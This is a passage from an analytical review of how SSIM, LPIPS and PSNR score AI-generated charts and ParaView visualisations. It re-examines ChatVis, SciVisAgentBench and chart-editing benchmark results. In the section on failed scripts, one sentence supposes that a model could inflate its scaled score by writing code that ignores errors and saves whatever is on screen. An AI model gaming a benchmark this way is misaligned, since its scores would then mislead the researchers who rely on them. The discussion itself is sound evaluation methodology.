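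Gemma's average human score of 1.90 is hard to reconcile with its share of blank pictures. If 65% of its pictures were blank and scored 1, the rest must have averaged about 3.5, above the 3.37 for ChatGPT-4o, the best model in the study. Gemma's visible drawings were probably not that good, so its published average may leave out some of the blanks.

### Scatterplots sorted into groups

LPIPS does better in a study of scatterplots, even though its network was trained on photographs. *Seeing Eye to AI?* (Long, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2025) uses data from an earlier experiment in which 18 people with scientific backgrounds sorted 247 small scatterplots into groups of similar ones. The earlier researchers calculated a distance for each pair of plots. When each person puts every plot in only one group, this distance is the share of people who separated the pair. The researchers used these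 distances to form 20 consensus groups.

Long and colleagues calculated LPIPS for all 30,381 pairs of plots, formed 20 groups in the same way and compared them with the human groups. They also tested plain network features without LPIPS's learned weights. Their comparison included a version of MS-SSIM whose scale weights Veras and Collins had tuned on the same scatterplots. The table uses two measures of agreement between groupings, both of which are 0 at chance level and 1 for identical groups.

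| Measure | Adjusted Rand index | Adjusted mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| MS-SSIM, tuned on these plots | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| LPIPS (SqueezeNet) | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| AlexNet, equal weights | 0.24 | 0.41 |

Two of the three LPIPS versions beat the tuned MS-SSIM on both measures without any training on charts. When Long and colleagues replaced the trained network with random filters, agreement fell to about that of squared error, so features learned from photographs are also useful for comparing scatterplots. The weights learned from human judgements of photographic patches added little, since AlexNet did about as well without them. Later layers, which respond to larger patterns, usually matched people's judgements best.

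Even the best agreement is modest, at 0.24 out of a possible 1. Participants sorted different datasets by their overall appearance, such as a rising band or a round cloud. Checking a generated chart is a different task, because its points may form the right kind of cloud but have the wrong values. Long and colleagues also shrank every plot to 64 by 64 pixels, which preserves the shape of a cloud but makes axis labels unreadable.

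### Sizes, colours and shapes

Long and colleagues also tested the visual elements of charts separately. They compared LPIPS and other network distances with distances derived from existing human judgements about ten colours, ten marker shapes, ten circle sizes and 16 combinations of size and colour. Different groups of people had done five tasks, such as rating pairs, picking the odd one out of three and arranging all the items on a plane so that similar ones were close together.

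Agreement was best for size, where most networks had an almost perfect rank correlation with the distances from the arrangement task, compared with about 0.7 for squared error. For colour, correlations were around 0.75 in the other four tasks, but networks with random filters did only slightly worse, so training contributed little. People judged green to be closer to yellow than to teal, whereas LPIPS with AlexNet put it at about the same distance from both.

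Correlations with human judgements were weakest for shape, ranging from −0.25 to 0.5. People saw a plus sign and a diagonal cross as similar, and likewise a square and a diamond, presumably because one is a rotated version of the other. LPIPS with VGG, the best of the networks for shape, gave these pairs large distances. This doesn't match human judgements, but it may be useful for checking charts. If plus signs stand for one group of patients and diagonal crosses for another, swapping them is a serious error.

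When size and colour varied together, people arranging the circles grouped them first by colour and then by size. None of the networks reproduced this order, and training on photographs generally brought little improvement over squared error. Many charts depend on such an order. In a bubble chart where colour shows the continent and size shows the population, the wrong colour puts a country on the wrong continent, which is a more serious error than slightly misstating its population.

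### Edits that leave the data wrong

Editing is a harder test of whether a metric is sensitive to a chart's content, because a correct edit may change only a small part of the picture. *Charts Are Not Images* covers 30,836 edits to ten types of chart, such as removing a data point, changing a colour or adding a title. The reference images come from editing each chart's specification and re-rendering it. Image generators received the original chart and an instruction, and a multimodal language model graded the results from 1 to 5.

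The table compares two of the four generators. The last column shows how well each followed the instruction, according to the model judge.

| Task | Generator | SSIM | LPIPS | Instruction followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One edit | Imagen 4 | 0.773 | 0.409 | 1.58 |
| | GPT-Image | 0.730 | 0.538 | 3.47 |
| Several edits at once | Imagen 4 | 0.696 | 0.555 | 1.26 |
| | GPT-Image | 0.702 | 0.579 | 2.51 |
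| Edits in conversation | Imagen 4 | 0.718 | 0.492 | 1.35 |
| | GPT-Image | 0.673 | 0.526 | 4.59 |
| Edits to a marked area | Imagen 4 | 0.842 | 0.505 | 1.40 |
| | GPT-Image | 0.836 | 0.521 | 2.39 |
| Style transfer | Imagen 4 | 0.850 | 0.480 | 1.30 |
| | GPT-Image | 0.844 | 0.493 | 3.06 |

GPT-Image followed the instructions better than Imagen 4 in all five tasks, but LPIPS ranks Imagen 4 higher in all five and SSIM in four. The disagreement is greatest for edits in conversation, where GPT-Image received 4.59 out of 5 and Imagen 4 received 1.35.

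The judge also gave Imagen the lowest marks for preserving the rest of the chart, so its high scores didn't come from returning the original chart unchanged. Its charts resembled the references in their pixels but contained almost none of the right words. On single edits, their text had a similarity of only 0.07 to the reference text, compared with 0.21 for GPT-Image.

In these results, the image scores clearly conflict with a model judge's ratings, but no people graded the edits. A judge that is told the instruction will naturally give weight to whether the generator followed it. But the finding that Imagen's labels are illegible doesn't depend on the judge, because a text-recognition program measured legibility.

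*ChartSync* (Yu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) covers the same kind of task and provides the strongest support of any of these studies for using SSIM on individual charts. Three experts scored 200 chart edits, and SSIM's correlation with their scores was 0.695 (Pearson) and 0.688 (Spearman). These are sample-level correlations with human opinion, so neither averaging over models nor a biased model judge can explain them.

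SSIM also makes clear errors on the same benchmark. In 235 of the benchmark's edits, changing a number also requires changing a shape. For instance, if a pie chart's label changes from 20% to 35%, the slice has to grow. A model judge scored whether the shapes matched the new values. The table shows both scores, out of 100, for four of the 14 image editors tested.

| Editor | SSIM | Shapes match the new values |
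|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro | 91.3 | 24.3 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 90.0 | 13.8 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 83.2 | 83.7 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 81.3 | 74.5 |

The two editors with the highest SSIM usually failed to redraw the shapes. If an editor changes a pie chart's label but leaves the old slice, the result is almost identical to the correct picture, so SSIM barely falls. Yet across all 14 editors, SSIM and the shape score have a Spearman correlation of about 0.63. Much of that correlation comes from the two editors at the bottom of the ranking, which had SSIM scores below 27 and also did badly on shapes.

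Yu and colleagues also tested a model that first reconstructed the chart's plotting code, then edited it and rendered the chart again. According to the model judge, this method made 93% of the requested text changes, more than all but one of the image editors, but its SSIM was only 54.8. Redrawing a chart moves and restyles everything in it, while an image editor can leave most of the pixels unchanged. Part of the low score reflects real damage, because the judge gave the unedited parts of these charts only 37 out of 100. SSIM alone can't show how much of the loss comes from such damage rather than harmless differences in layout.

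### Why the correlations differ

Averaging explains much of the contrast in the SVG study. Suppose that LPIPS could tell which models draw better on average, but nothing about which of one model's pictures are good. Its sample-level correlation would then be

r = R · √(p · q)

where R is the Pearson correlation over the model averages, p is the share of the variation in human ratings that lies between models, and q is the same share for LPIPS. Zini and colleagues report R as −0.72. If a quarter of the variation in both lies between models, r is −0.72 · 0.25 = −0.18. They measured −0.17. The quarter is only an assumption, but the example shows that both of LPIPS's results are compatible with a metric that knows almost nothing about individual drawings.

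A wide range of quality also raises correlations. The editors in ChartSync run from ones that ruin the whole chart (average SSIM of 24) to ones that preserve nearly all of it (91), and most metrics can tell those apart. The effect of a narrower range can be estimated with a standard formula:

r′ = u · r / √(1 − r² + u² · r²)

Here u is the spread of the ratings in the narrower group divided by their spread in the full group. The formula assumes a straight-line relation with the same scatter everywhere. If SSIM's correlation is 0.695 over all edits, it falls to 0.44 among edits whose ratings vary half as much, and to 0.23 among edits whose ratings vary a quarter as much. As models improve and produce fewer ruined charts, a correlation measured on current outputs will overstate how well SSIM can rank future ones.

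Results from one type of picture may not apply to another, because the same change in pixels can mean different things. When people compare scatterplots at a glance, they look at the overall pattern of the points, which LPIPS responds to, but the meaning of an edited pie chart can depend on whether one label matches its slice. *Vision2Code* (Periasami, Wang and Dhingra, 2026) tested a broader mixture, including charts, geometry figures, circuit diagrams, documents and 3D scenes. Models reproduced these in Python, and four people rated 180 of the results. SSIM and PSNR agreed with the ratings substantially less well than a model judge that used a separate rubric for each dataset.

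Finally, the raters answered different questions. Some sorted plots by appearance, some graded how well a drawing fitted a prompt, and others compared a figure with its reference on five criteria. Even a small difference in procedure can mix these questions. In *VegaChat* (2026), ten people rated how well 171 generated charts matched their references, but they also saw the prompts. The researchers think this probably affected the ratings, since raters may have given a chart credit for following the prompt even where it differed from the reference. SSIM and LPIPS compare only the two pictures, so they would miss that part of the rating even if they measured likeness perfectly.

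## What happens when a prompt allows several correct pictures?

Each task in a benchmark usually has one reference image, but many pictures may fit its prompt. If a user requests a 3D view of a tooth without naming a background colour, a white background and a grey one are equally correct, but SSIM and LPIPS count any difference from the reference's background as an error. The test tasks for ChatVis, an assistant that writes ParaView scripts, show how much this can worsen a score. They also include a picture with an almost perfect score whose colour scale ends about a quarter lower than the reference's.

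### Twenty tasks with two prompts each

Peterka and colleagues wrote 20 tasks. Eight are standard operations, such as cutting away part of a dataset or plotting values along a line. Ten come from the tests that ParaView's developers use to check new versions, which add technical steps such as reading and writing different file formats. The last two come from scientists' own work. One shows ocean currents, and the other compares two reconstructions of a nanocrystal side by side. The researchers wrote a Python script by hand for each task, and the picture it draws is the reference image.

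Each task has a detailed "full prompt", which uses ParaView's own terms, and a shorter, more conversational "quick prompt". For the ocean task, the full prompt gives the formula for converting the velocities and requires the tubes that mark the currents to fill 90% of the image. The quick prompt leaves out the formula and only requires the tubes to fill most of the image. A picture in which they fill 75% would satisfy the quick prompt but not the full one, yet both prompts have the same reference image.

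With full prompts, ChatVis completed 95% of the tasks, with an average SSIM of 0.80 and an average LPIPS distance of 0.26. With quick prompts, it completed 75%, and the averages were 0.78 and 0.33. These averages leave out failed tasks, so they cover 19 pictures for full prompts and 15 for quick prompts. They also don't show whether the worse scores come from mistakes or from legitimate choices that the quick prompts left to the model.

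Comparing scripts instead of pictures would not avoid the problem, because correct scripts vary too. Peterka and colleagues also reasoned that the purpose of the code is to produce a picture. Similar code is weak evidence of success. In one of their examples, OpenAI's o1 pro wrote a script with the right steps in a sensible order, but it crashed because it called several functions that don't exist in ParaView. On SciVisAgentBench, Ai and colleagues used a neural network called CodeBERT to measure how alike two scripts are. They left the measure out of their results because correct and incorrect scripts often received similar scores.

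### The price of a grey background

The ChatVis prompts rarely mention lighting, window size or background colour. Peterka and colleagues left these out deliberately because real users do the same, and they expected the model to use ParaView's defaults or make a reasonable choice. In the camera-reset task, ChatVis performed the requested operations correctly, but its background differed from the reference's because the prompt didn't specify one. The picture from o1 pro had a real error because it showed only part of the dataset.

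The cost of a different background is easy to calculate for SSIM. If the reference is white (level 255) and the generated picture has a grey background at level 87, every window that contains only background scores

SSIM = (2 · 255 · 87 + 6.5) / (255² + 87² + 6.5) = 44,376.5 / 72,600.5 ≈ 0.61

The rest of the picture doesn't affect this value. If such windows make up 70% of the picture, the average SSIM is at most 0.73 even when the object is drawn perfectly, and PSNR is only about 5 decibels. If they make up 80%, the maximum SSIM is 0.69, while a blank white picture would score at least 0.80 because its background matches.

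ParaView's default backgrounds are close to this grey. PyVista's *Named Colors*, part of the documentation for a Python plotting library, lists the old and new default colours. They convert to grey levels of about 90 and 94, and score 0.63 and 0.65 against white. A black background would score 0.0001. So when a prompt doesn't specify a background, the penalty can range from nothing to almost the whole score, depending on the background chosen for the reference.

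Differences between white and grey backgrounds also occur in practice. In *Automating Scientific Visualization with a Large Language Model*, Mallick, Yildiz and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier version of ChatVis on five tasks. In the simplest one, GPT-4 without ChatVis drew the requested surface correctly, but on a grey background, while the reference was white. ChatVis matched the reference because it had learned to set a white background. The researchers supplied ChatVis with example code, so it may have learned their style preferences along with ParaView's commands. If the same happened in the 2025 study, where ChatVis had better image scores than five models working without it, part of its lead may come from using the same style as the reference images.

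### A different colour scale for 0.01

The ocean picture traces 2,500 particles through two simulated years of currents. Tubes mark their paths, small cones show the direction of flow, and colour shows the speed. The colour bar in ChatVis's version runs from 0 to 0.34, while the reference's runs from 0 to 0.46. ChatVis's version still has an SSIM of 0.99 and an LPIPS distance of 0.01, scores that suggest it is interchangeable with the reference.

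Peterka and colleagues traced the difference to the two scripts adding the tubes and the cones in opposite orders. The layer added last sets the range of the colour bar that both layers share. The prompt doesn't specify the order, so the researchers consider both pictures correct and call the discrepancy "not exactly an error". They add that a more explicit prompt would have resolved the ambiguity.

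This is a fair defence of ChatVis, which had no information about the order in the reference script, but the two pictures may not be equally useful. A reader who takes the end of the colour bar as the top speed would get a value 35% higher from the reference than from ChatVis's picture. If ParaView also coloured the tubes and cones by the shorter scale, as a shared colour bar suggests, all speeds above 0.34 probably have the same colour.

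The numbers on the colour bar take up too little of the picture to affect the scores much. In a picture of 2294 by 1440 pixels, an 11-pixel window has 3.3 million positions, and a number 100 pixels wide and 40 high overlaps the window in about 5,500 of them. Even if SSIM were 0 at all of these positions, the average would drop by less than 0.002.

The nanocrystal picture scored slightly worse, with an SSIM of 0.97 and an LPIPS distance of 0.05. Peterka and colleagues mention only differences in the colour and font of the title and colour-bar text, which the prompt also left open. The two scenes are too different for a controlled comparison, but a scientist would probably care more about the speed scale than the font, and the picture with the different speed scale scored better on both metrics.

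### Camera, colours and other open choices

Researchers have measured how SSIM responds to some of the choices that prompts leave open. Its likely responses to the others, and LPIPS's likely responses to all of them, are inferred from how the metrics work.

The camera probably matters most, because moving it shifts nearly every edge in the picture. In the 2024 tests, the model and the reference used slightly different zoom levels when the prompt didn't specify a camera position. If one picture is 1920 pixels wide and the other shows the same scene 5% larger, points at the left and right edges move by 48 pixels. SSIM with an 8-pixel window gives a thin line the full penalty once it shifts by 8 pixels, and only points within 160 pixels of the centre move less than that. LPIPS should penalise small shifts less, but the published tests on shifted photographs didn't cover shifts close to 48 pixels.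 A prompt for an isometric view leaves the camera position even more open, because the view can be from any of a box's eight corners.

A brighter lamp should mainly change SSIM's luminance factor, with a much larger effect on dark surfaces than on bright ones. Moving the lamp shifts the highlights and shadows, which should lower SSIM's structure factor and raise the LPIPS distance.

In *On a structural similarity index approach for floating-point data*, Baker, Pinard and Hammerling (2022) compared colour maps of original climate data with maps of the same data after compression. They changed one plotting choice at a time, making the same change in both maps. The table shows SSIM for precipitation, where viewers would be unlikely to notice the effect of the compression.

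| Change made to both maps | SSIM |
|---|---|
| None | 0.992 |
| No coastlines | 0.990 |
| Wider colour range | 0.999 |
| Filled contours instead of coloured cells | 0.969 |
| 100 dots per inch instead of 300 | 0.993 |
| Equal-area map projection | 0.992 |
| "Prism" colour map | 0.884 |

The data are the same in every row, but the score varies by more than 0.1. The prism map has more abrupt colour changes than the default one, so small differences in the data become larger differences in the picture. A wider colour range makes those differences smaller. For surface temperature, a smoother variable, no change brought SSIM below 0.995. These effects arise even when both pictures use the same settings, so a benchmark's choice of colour map partly determines how much a data error lowers the score.

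When the model and the reference use different colour maps, the loss should be larger. ParaView's old default map, Cool to Warm, runs from dark blue through pale grey to dark red, so a greyscale version is lightest in the middle. Viridis, a common choice in Python, gets steadily lighter from dark purple to yellow. In the upper half of the data range, Cool to Warm therefore darkens as the values rise, while Viridis brightens. SSIM's structure factor would be negative there even if both pictures showed the same data. LPIPS uses colour as well as shape, so its distance should also increase, but the formula alone doesn't show by how much.

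Baker and colleagues recommend removing labels and grid lines before using SSIM. They also exclude scatter plots, plots with a lot of white space, and plots that use symbols such as arrows. The ocean picture has a labelled colour bar, a white background and thousands of small marks, so by these criteria it is a poor fit for SSIM.

A different font should lower the score only slightly in a picture dominated by a 3D object, and more in a diagram full of labels. It may also move every data point, because many plotting programs shrink the plot to make room for wide axis labels. Visualisation developers allow for such differences in their own tests. VTK, the library on which ParaView is built, offers an SSIM-based test with a looser setting for images that contain text or depend on the graphics driver. The test also uses a threshold, so small differences don't count, whereas a benchmark that averages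 SSIM counts them all.

If the prompt doesn't specify a canvas size, the evaluator has to resize one of the pictures before comparing them, which blurs or shifts thin marks. Drawing order changes pixels only where objects overlap, apart from side effects such as the ocean picture's colour bar. In a crowded scatter plot, the group drawn last may hide much of another group, but the SSIM and LPIPS scores should change little if the overlap is small.

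The software version matters whenever a script relies on defaults. In August 2025, Kitware's *ParaView 6.0.0 Release Notes* (2025) announced a new default background and replaced the Cool to Warm colour map with one called Fast. Kitware, which leads ParaView's development, then found that it had defined the new map incorrectly, with the lightest colour too bright and in the wrong place. It corrected the map in September (*ParaView 6.0.1 Release Notes*, 2025).

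The ChatVis tests used version 5.13.1, so the same script could draw three different pictures in 5.13.1, 6.0.0 and 6.0.1. The change of background alone would barely lower the SSIM score, since the old and new greys score 0.999 against each other. The new colour map would probably lower it more, because it changes the data region itself. The effect of a slightly different background on LPIPS is harder to predict, because LPIPS scales the features at every position to the same length, which can magnify small changes where the network responds only weakly.

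A prompt for a chart may leave even the chart type open. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), a benchmark on ambiguous requests, accepts any of six types when the user gives no hint, including bar charts and heat maps. If the user wants to see a trend, it accepts a bar chart or a line chart. These two can show the same numbers but share few marks, so a full-reference metric would probably score one poorly against the other.

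### Stricter prompts and single outcomes

The simplest remedy is to specify more in the prompt. One SciVisAgentBench task gives the position of the line where the flow paths start, the number of starting points, the thickness of the tubes, the colour map, the background and the camera. A score on this task is better evidence of the model's mistakes, but the user has already made most of the decisions. ChatVis is meant to help people who aren't experts in ParaView, and few of them could write such a prompt. Even a long prompt can leave out a detail. The full ocean prompt specifies the radius and height of the cones and the number of polygons in each, but not whether the tubes or the cones come first.

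Ai and colleagues accept only tasks with a single correct outcome. Experts in each field write each task and specify the rendering method, camera and colours. Visualisation researchers then carry it out independently, looking for places where two reasonable people would produce different pictures. If they find any, the team adds requirements or drops the task.

This makes results easier to reproduce, but a prompt can still allow several correct pictures. In one task, the model has to load a scan of a lobster, extract its outer surface and colour it red-orange. The rubric accepts any red-orange that resembles a real lobster, while SSIM and LPIPS compare the shade with the one in the reference image.

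*An Evaluation-Centric Paradigm for Scientific Visualization Agents* (2025), an earlier position paper, suggests two other ways to narrow a task, which are to shorten it or to start the model from a half-finished result. It also describes checks on the program's internal settings, such as whether a surface is at the correct data value. Such a check doesn't depend on the background, but somebody has to write one for each task.

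### Rendering again, from several sides

If the model saves its ParaView scene as well as a picture, the evaluator can redraw the scene with a standard camera and background, as Ai and colleagues do when necessary. This removes the penalty for a grey background without restricting the prompt, but it can also repair real mistakes. In the camera-reset task, a standard camera would hide o1 pro's error. The evaluator therefore has to standardise only the settings that the prompt leaves open, which can differ from task to task. Redrawing also leaves any difference in colour range, unless the evaluator resets that too.

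Ai and colleagues also score each scene from the front, the side and a diagonal, and average the results. This makes the score less dependent on one viewpoint and can reveal errors on the far side of an object. If an object scores 0.98 from the front and one other direction but 0.65 from the third, the average drops to 0.87, reflecting a problem that the front view alone would have missed. But the method needs a 3D scene, so it can't be used for an ordinary chart. It also doesn't score the model's own choice of view, which can determine whether a scientist sees the important feature.

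### More than one reference

According to ParaView's testing guide, a test can have several reference images, because some tests give slightly different results on different computers. A benchmark could also use several reference images to cover different design choices, compare each generated picture with all of them, and keep the best score. A benchmark with reference scripts, such as ChatVis, could generate many of these alternatives automatically.

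The number of alternatives grows quickly, however. Three backgrounds, four colour maps, eight isometric views and two drawing orders make 192 references, and the possible values of a continuous choice such as zoom can't all be listed. Keeping only the best of 192 scores also makes a wrong picture more likely to score well, because it needs to resemble only one of the references.

Another option is to let the model ask the user for missing details. *DV-World* (2026), a benchmark for charting agents, points out that a capable agent can give a wrong answer only because the request was incomplete, for instance if the user asks for "recent" data without naming a period. In *VisInteract* (2026), a simulated user has a hidden list of requirements, and judges score the chart against that list. A request for recent enrolment figures might mean last year, the last five years or all years, but the simulated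 user has only one of these in mind. A single reference is then fair if the model can find out everything that affects the score. Few real users would answer questions about fonts and lighting, so the evaluator would still have to discount differences in those details.

None of these methods handles open-ended work well. A scientist exploring a new simulation often doesn't know in advance which surface, angle or colour range will reveal something, and two very different pictures may lead to the same discovery. Ai and colleagues exclude such tasks and call this a pragmatic trade-off for reliable scoring. A high score on their benchmark is therefore much stronger evidence that a model can carry out a visualisation an expert has designed than that it can design one itself.

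Their object-identification tasks are a partial exception. The model receives an unlabelled 3D scan, adjusts the colours and transparency until the inside is visible, and names the object. Many pictures can lead to the right answer, so the evaluator can check the answer without requiring a particular picture. But a correct answer may be a lucky guess, and it doesn't show that the picture would help anyone else recognise the object.

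## What do averages hide when some scripts fail to run?

SSIM and LPIPS need a picture to score, and a script that crashes doesn't produce one. When models fail on different tasks, their average scores depend on how the researchers treat the missing pictures. The ChatVis study left them out, so each model's average covers a different set of tasks. SciVisAgentBench counts every failure as a complete mismatch, so its averages mostly reflect how often the agents finished.

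### Three pictures out of twenty

Peterka and colleagues compared ChatVis with five language models that worked without it. The table's unscaled scores are the published averages over completed tasks, and the formulas below convert them to the scaled scores.

| Model | Tasks completed | SSIM | LPIPS | PSNR | Scaled SSIM | Scaled LPIPS | Scaled PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatVis | 19 of 20 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 40.1 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 38.1 |
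| o1 pro | 10 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 35.7 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 17.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 34.4 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 8 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 32.8 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 13.1 |
| o3-mini-high | 7 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 30.7 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 24.7 | 0.09 | 0.94 | 3.7 |

Llama's average SSIM of 0.57 is just below o3-mini-high's 0.58, but it comes from only three pictures. If one of them had scored 0.3 higher, Llama's average would have been 0.67, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The same change to one ChatVis picture would raise ChatVis's average by less than 0.02.

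Models probably complete easier tasks more often, so averaging only the successful runs would inflate the scores of models that fail a lot. But a task that is hard to program doesn't necessarily get a low image score. The ocean and nanocrystal tasks were the most complex, and none of the five unassisted models wrote a working script for either. ChatVis completed both, with SSIM scores of 0.99 and 0.97. Without those two scores, its average would fall from 0.80 to 0.78 over the remaining 17 pictures. The other models' averages therefore leave out two tasks on which a working script might have scored high.

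Completing more tasks can also lower an average. Peterka and colleagues tested a version of ChatVis that had no access to ParaView's documentation but could revise a crashing script up to five times. It completed 14 tasks with an average SSIM of 0.69, while o1 pro completed 10 with an average of 0.70, so this version of ChatVis looks slightly worse by SSIM alone. If a model has ten pictures averaging 0.70 and then completes four more tasks at 0.60 each, its average drops to 0.67, although its user has more usable pictures.

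### A zero for every failure

Peterka and colleagues mention scaling as an alternative, but their tables give the unscaled averages. If r is the share of tasks completed, the scaled scores are

PSNR_scaled = r · PSNR

SSIM_scaled = r · SSIM

LPIPS_scaled = 1 − r · (1 − LPIPS)

For ChatVis, SSIM becomes 0.95 · 0.80 = 0.76, and for o1 pro it becomes 0.50 · 0.70 = 0.35. The LPIPS formula differs because lower scores are better, and for o1 pro it gives 1 − 0.50 · 0.55 = 0.725. Each result equals the average over all 20 tasks when every failed task is scored as 0 for SSIM, 0 decibels for PSNR and 1 for LPIPS.

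Scaling moves o1 pro from fourth to second on LPIPS because o1 pro completed more tasks than the two models that had been just ahead of it. Scaling also widens the small SSIM gap between ChatVis's full and quick prompts, because quick prompts led to more failures. The scaled scores are 0.76 for full prompts and 0.59 for quick ones.

Scoring a crash as 0 is harsh, since an empty white canvas can score 0.80 or more against a mostly white reference. Peterka and colleagues count a script as successful if it runs without errors, whatever it draws, so the empty canvas would also count as a completed task. A model could therefore improve its scaled score by writing code that ignores errors and saves whatever is on the screen.

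### How does an infinite score enter an average?

Identical pictures have an infinite PSNR, so a single exact match would make the average infinite. Exact matches are possible in the ChatVis tests because ParaView draws both the reference and the generated picture. But ChatVis's published average is 40.1 decibels, and Peterka and colleagues don't explain whether no picture matched exactly, or whether they left out the exact matches or replaced infinity with a finite number.

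How a program handles an infinite PSNR can affect the average more than the quality of the other pictures does. Suppose three pictures have a PSNR of 20 decibels and a fourth is identical to its reference, so its PSNR is infinite. The average is 40 if the program caps PSNR at 100, 30 if it caps PSNR at 60, and 20 if it skips the identical picture. Averaging the squared errors first and converting the result to decibels gives 21.2. This avoids the infinity, but the worst pictures then dominate the score.

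A near-match can also distort the average, even though its PSNR is finite. If a single colour value in a picture of 1000 by 600 pixels is off by one level, the PSNR is about 111 decibels. One such picture among ChatVis's 19 would contribute almost 6 decibels to the average, which is more than the gap between ChatVis and o1 pro.

### Six agents and one completion rate

SciVisAgentBench reports only scaled image scores. Its 108 tasks form five suites, covering ParaView, molecules, microscope images, topology and the identification of unknown objects. Ai and colleagues calculated image scores only for the ParaView suite, where they could control the camera and background. Judging by the published percentages, that suite has 48 tasks, including volume rendering, surface extraction, flow visualisation and plotting.

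Six combinations of an agent and a language model each attempted every task three times. Two use ChatVis, and two use ParaView-MCP, which operates ParaView through a fixed set of tools. The other two use Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, general-purpose coding agents that received no ParaView documentation.

The overall score, out of 100, is based mainly on grades from a model judge, Claude Opus 4.6. The judge receives the generated picture alongside the reference and grades each rubric item from 0 to 10. The score also depends on factors such as saving the right files, running time and the amount of text the model processed. The table gives averages and standard deviations over the three attempts. The "SSIM ÷ completion" column is calculated from the published figures.

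| Agent and model | Completion rate (%) | Scaled SSIM | SSIM ÷ completion | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatVis, GPT-5.2 | 44.4 ± 1.2 | 0.44 ± 0.01 | 0.99 | 30.8 ± 1.1 |
| ChatVis, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.2 ± 3.6 | 0.50 ± 0.04 | 0.92 | 37.4 ± 3.0 |
| ParaView-MCP, GPT-5.2 | 46.5 ± 6.4 | 0.46 ± 0.06 | 0.99 | 24.6 ± 3.7 |
| ParaView-MCP, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.5 ± 15.1 | 0.54 ± 0.14 | 1.01 | 26.4 ± 8.8 |
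| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.9 ± 2.1 | 0.92 ± 0.02 | 0.94 | 62.6 ± 0.5 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 95.1 ± 2.4 | 0.92 ± 0.02 | 0.97 | 60.2 ± 1.4 |

Dividing the scaled SSIM by the completion rate should give the average SSIM of the completed pictures. The results are all between 0.92 and 1.01, so the agents' completed pictures seem to have similar SSIM scores. Claude Code's scaled SSIM is about twice that of ChatVis with GPT-5.2 because Claude Code completed about twice as many tasks.

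The standard deviations between attempts show the same pattern. For ParaView-MCP with Claude Sonnet 4.5, they were 15 percentage points for the completion rate and 0.14 for scaled SSIM. For ChatVis with GPT-5.2, they were 1.2 points and 0.01. Across the six combinations, scaled SSIM and the completion rate had a Pearson correlation of 0.997.

Undoing the scaling for the other two metrics gives a similar result. The completed images have an LPIPS distance of roughly 0.03 to 0.08 and a PSNR of 19 to 22 decibels. ParaView-MCP with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores slightly higher on PSNR than both coding agents.

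### A ratio above one

One ratio in the table is 1.01, but an average SSIM can't exceed 1. Rounding doesn't fully explain this, because the lowest value that rounds to 0.54 is 0.535, which is still slightly above the completion rate of 0.5347. The r in the scaling formula must therefore differ slightly from the published completion rate.

Ai and colleagues define r as the share of cases "successfully completed" and write its numerator as N_pass. They also publish a stricter pass rate, which requires a valid, non-empty output in the expected place, but r can't be that rate either. Claude Code's pass rate was 73.6%, which would limit its scaled SSIM to at most 0.74, but its scaled SSIM is 0.92.

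A more likely explanation is that the count of completed runs seems to depend partly on the judge's grades. Ai and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 grade the same results, and the completion rates changed, although whether a run ended in an error shouldn't depend on who grades it. The rate for ParaView-MCP with Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, rose from 53.5% to 59.7%. With GPT-5.2's completion rates, all six ratios fall between 0.89 and 0.95, and the two coding agents have the highest. This suggests their completed pictures were slightly closer to the references, but completion still accounts for nearly all of their lead.

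These calculations are estimates, because the paper doesn't give the unscaled averages. Publishing them would settle the matter.

### An SSIM of 0.92 and a score of 60

The two coding agents have a scaled SSIM of 0.92, close to the maximum of 1, but overall scores of only about 60 out of 100. The scales aren't directly comparable, and some of the missing points may reflect slow runs or misplaced files, but the judge also found specific faults in the pictures. In one task, the agent had to show a 3D object beside a histogram of its data, using the same colours for both. Claude Code got 10 out of 10 for the layout but only 6 for the histogram and 4 for matching the colours. On a lobster scan, it got 5 out of 10 for showing the animal's structure clearly.

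The image scores and the overall scores also rank the four weaker combinations differently. ParaView-MCP with Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest scaled SSIM of the four but the third-highest overall score. ChatVis with GPT-5.2 has the lowest scaled SSIM but the second-highest overall score. Of the six pairs of combinations, three are in the same order on both measures and three are in the opposite order, which is no better than chance.

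These reversals are weak evidence, because the SSIM differences are small compared with the variation between attempts. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, ParaView-MCP leads ChatVis by 0.04, but ParaView-MCP's standard deviation is 0.14. The overall scores separate some combinations more clearly. With GPT-5.2, ChatVis scored 30.8 (standard deviation 1.1) and ParaView-MCP scored 24.6 (standard deviation 3.7).

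If failed runs received an overall score of 0, completed runs averaged about 69 for ChatVis, 63 or 64 for the coding agents and 50 for ParaView-MCP. SSIM shows no such gap between ChatVis and ParaView-MCP. ChatVis processed far less text than the other agents and may have gained some of its points for efficiency, so the gap in picture quality is probably smaller than the gap in overall scores.

Ai and colleagues describe the image scores as consistent with the judge's, which is true of the main result: both put Claude Code and Codex far ahead. Across all six combinations, the two measures have a Pearson correlation of 0.95. But the completion rate alone correlates with the overall score at 0.97, so the image scores add little to the agreement. Ai and colleagues also conclude that the coding agents' pictures are structurally and perceptually closer to the references. The scaled scores are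 poor evidence for this, because they would look much the same if every completed picture were equally good.

A later experiment on the same suite is a better test because the completion rate hardly changed. *SciVisAgentSkills* (Ai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gave both coding agents a "skill", a package of written instructions and code examples for using ParaView.

| Agent | Skill | Completion rate (%) | Scaled SSIM | Scaled LPIPS | Overall score |
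|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | no | 97.9 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 62.6 |
| | yes | 95.8 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 73.9 |
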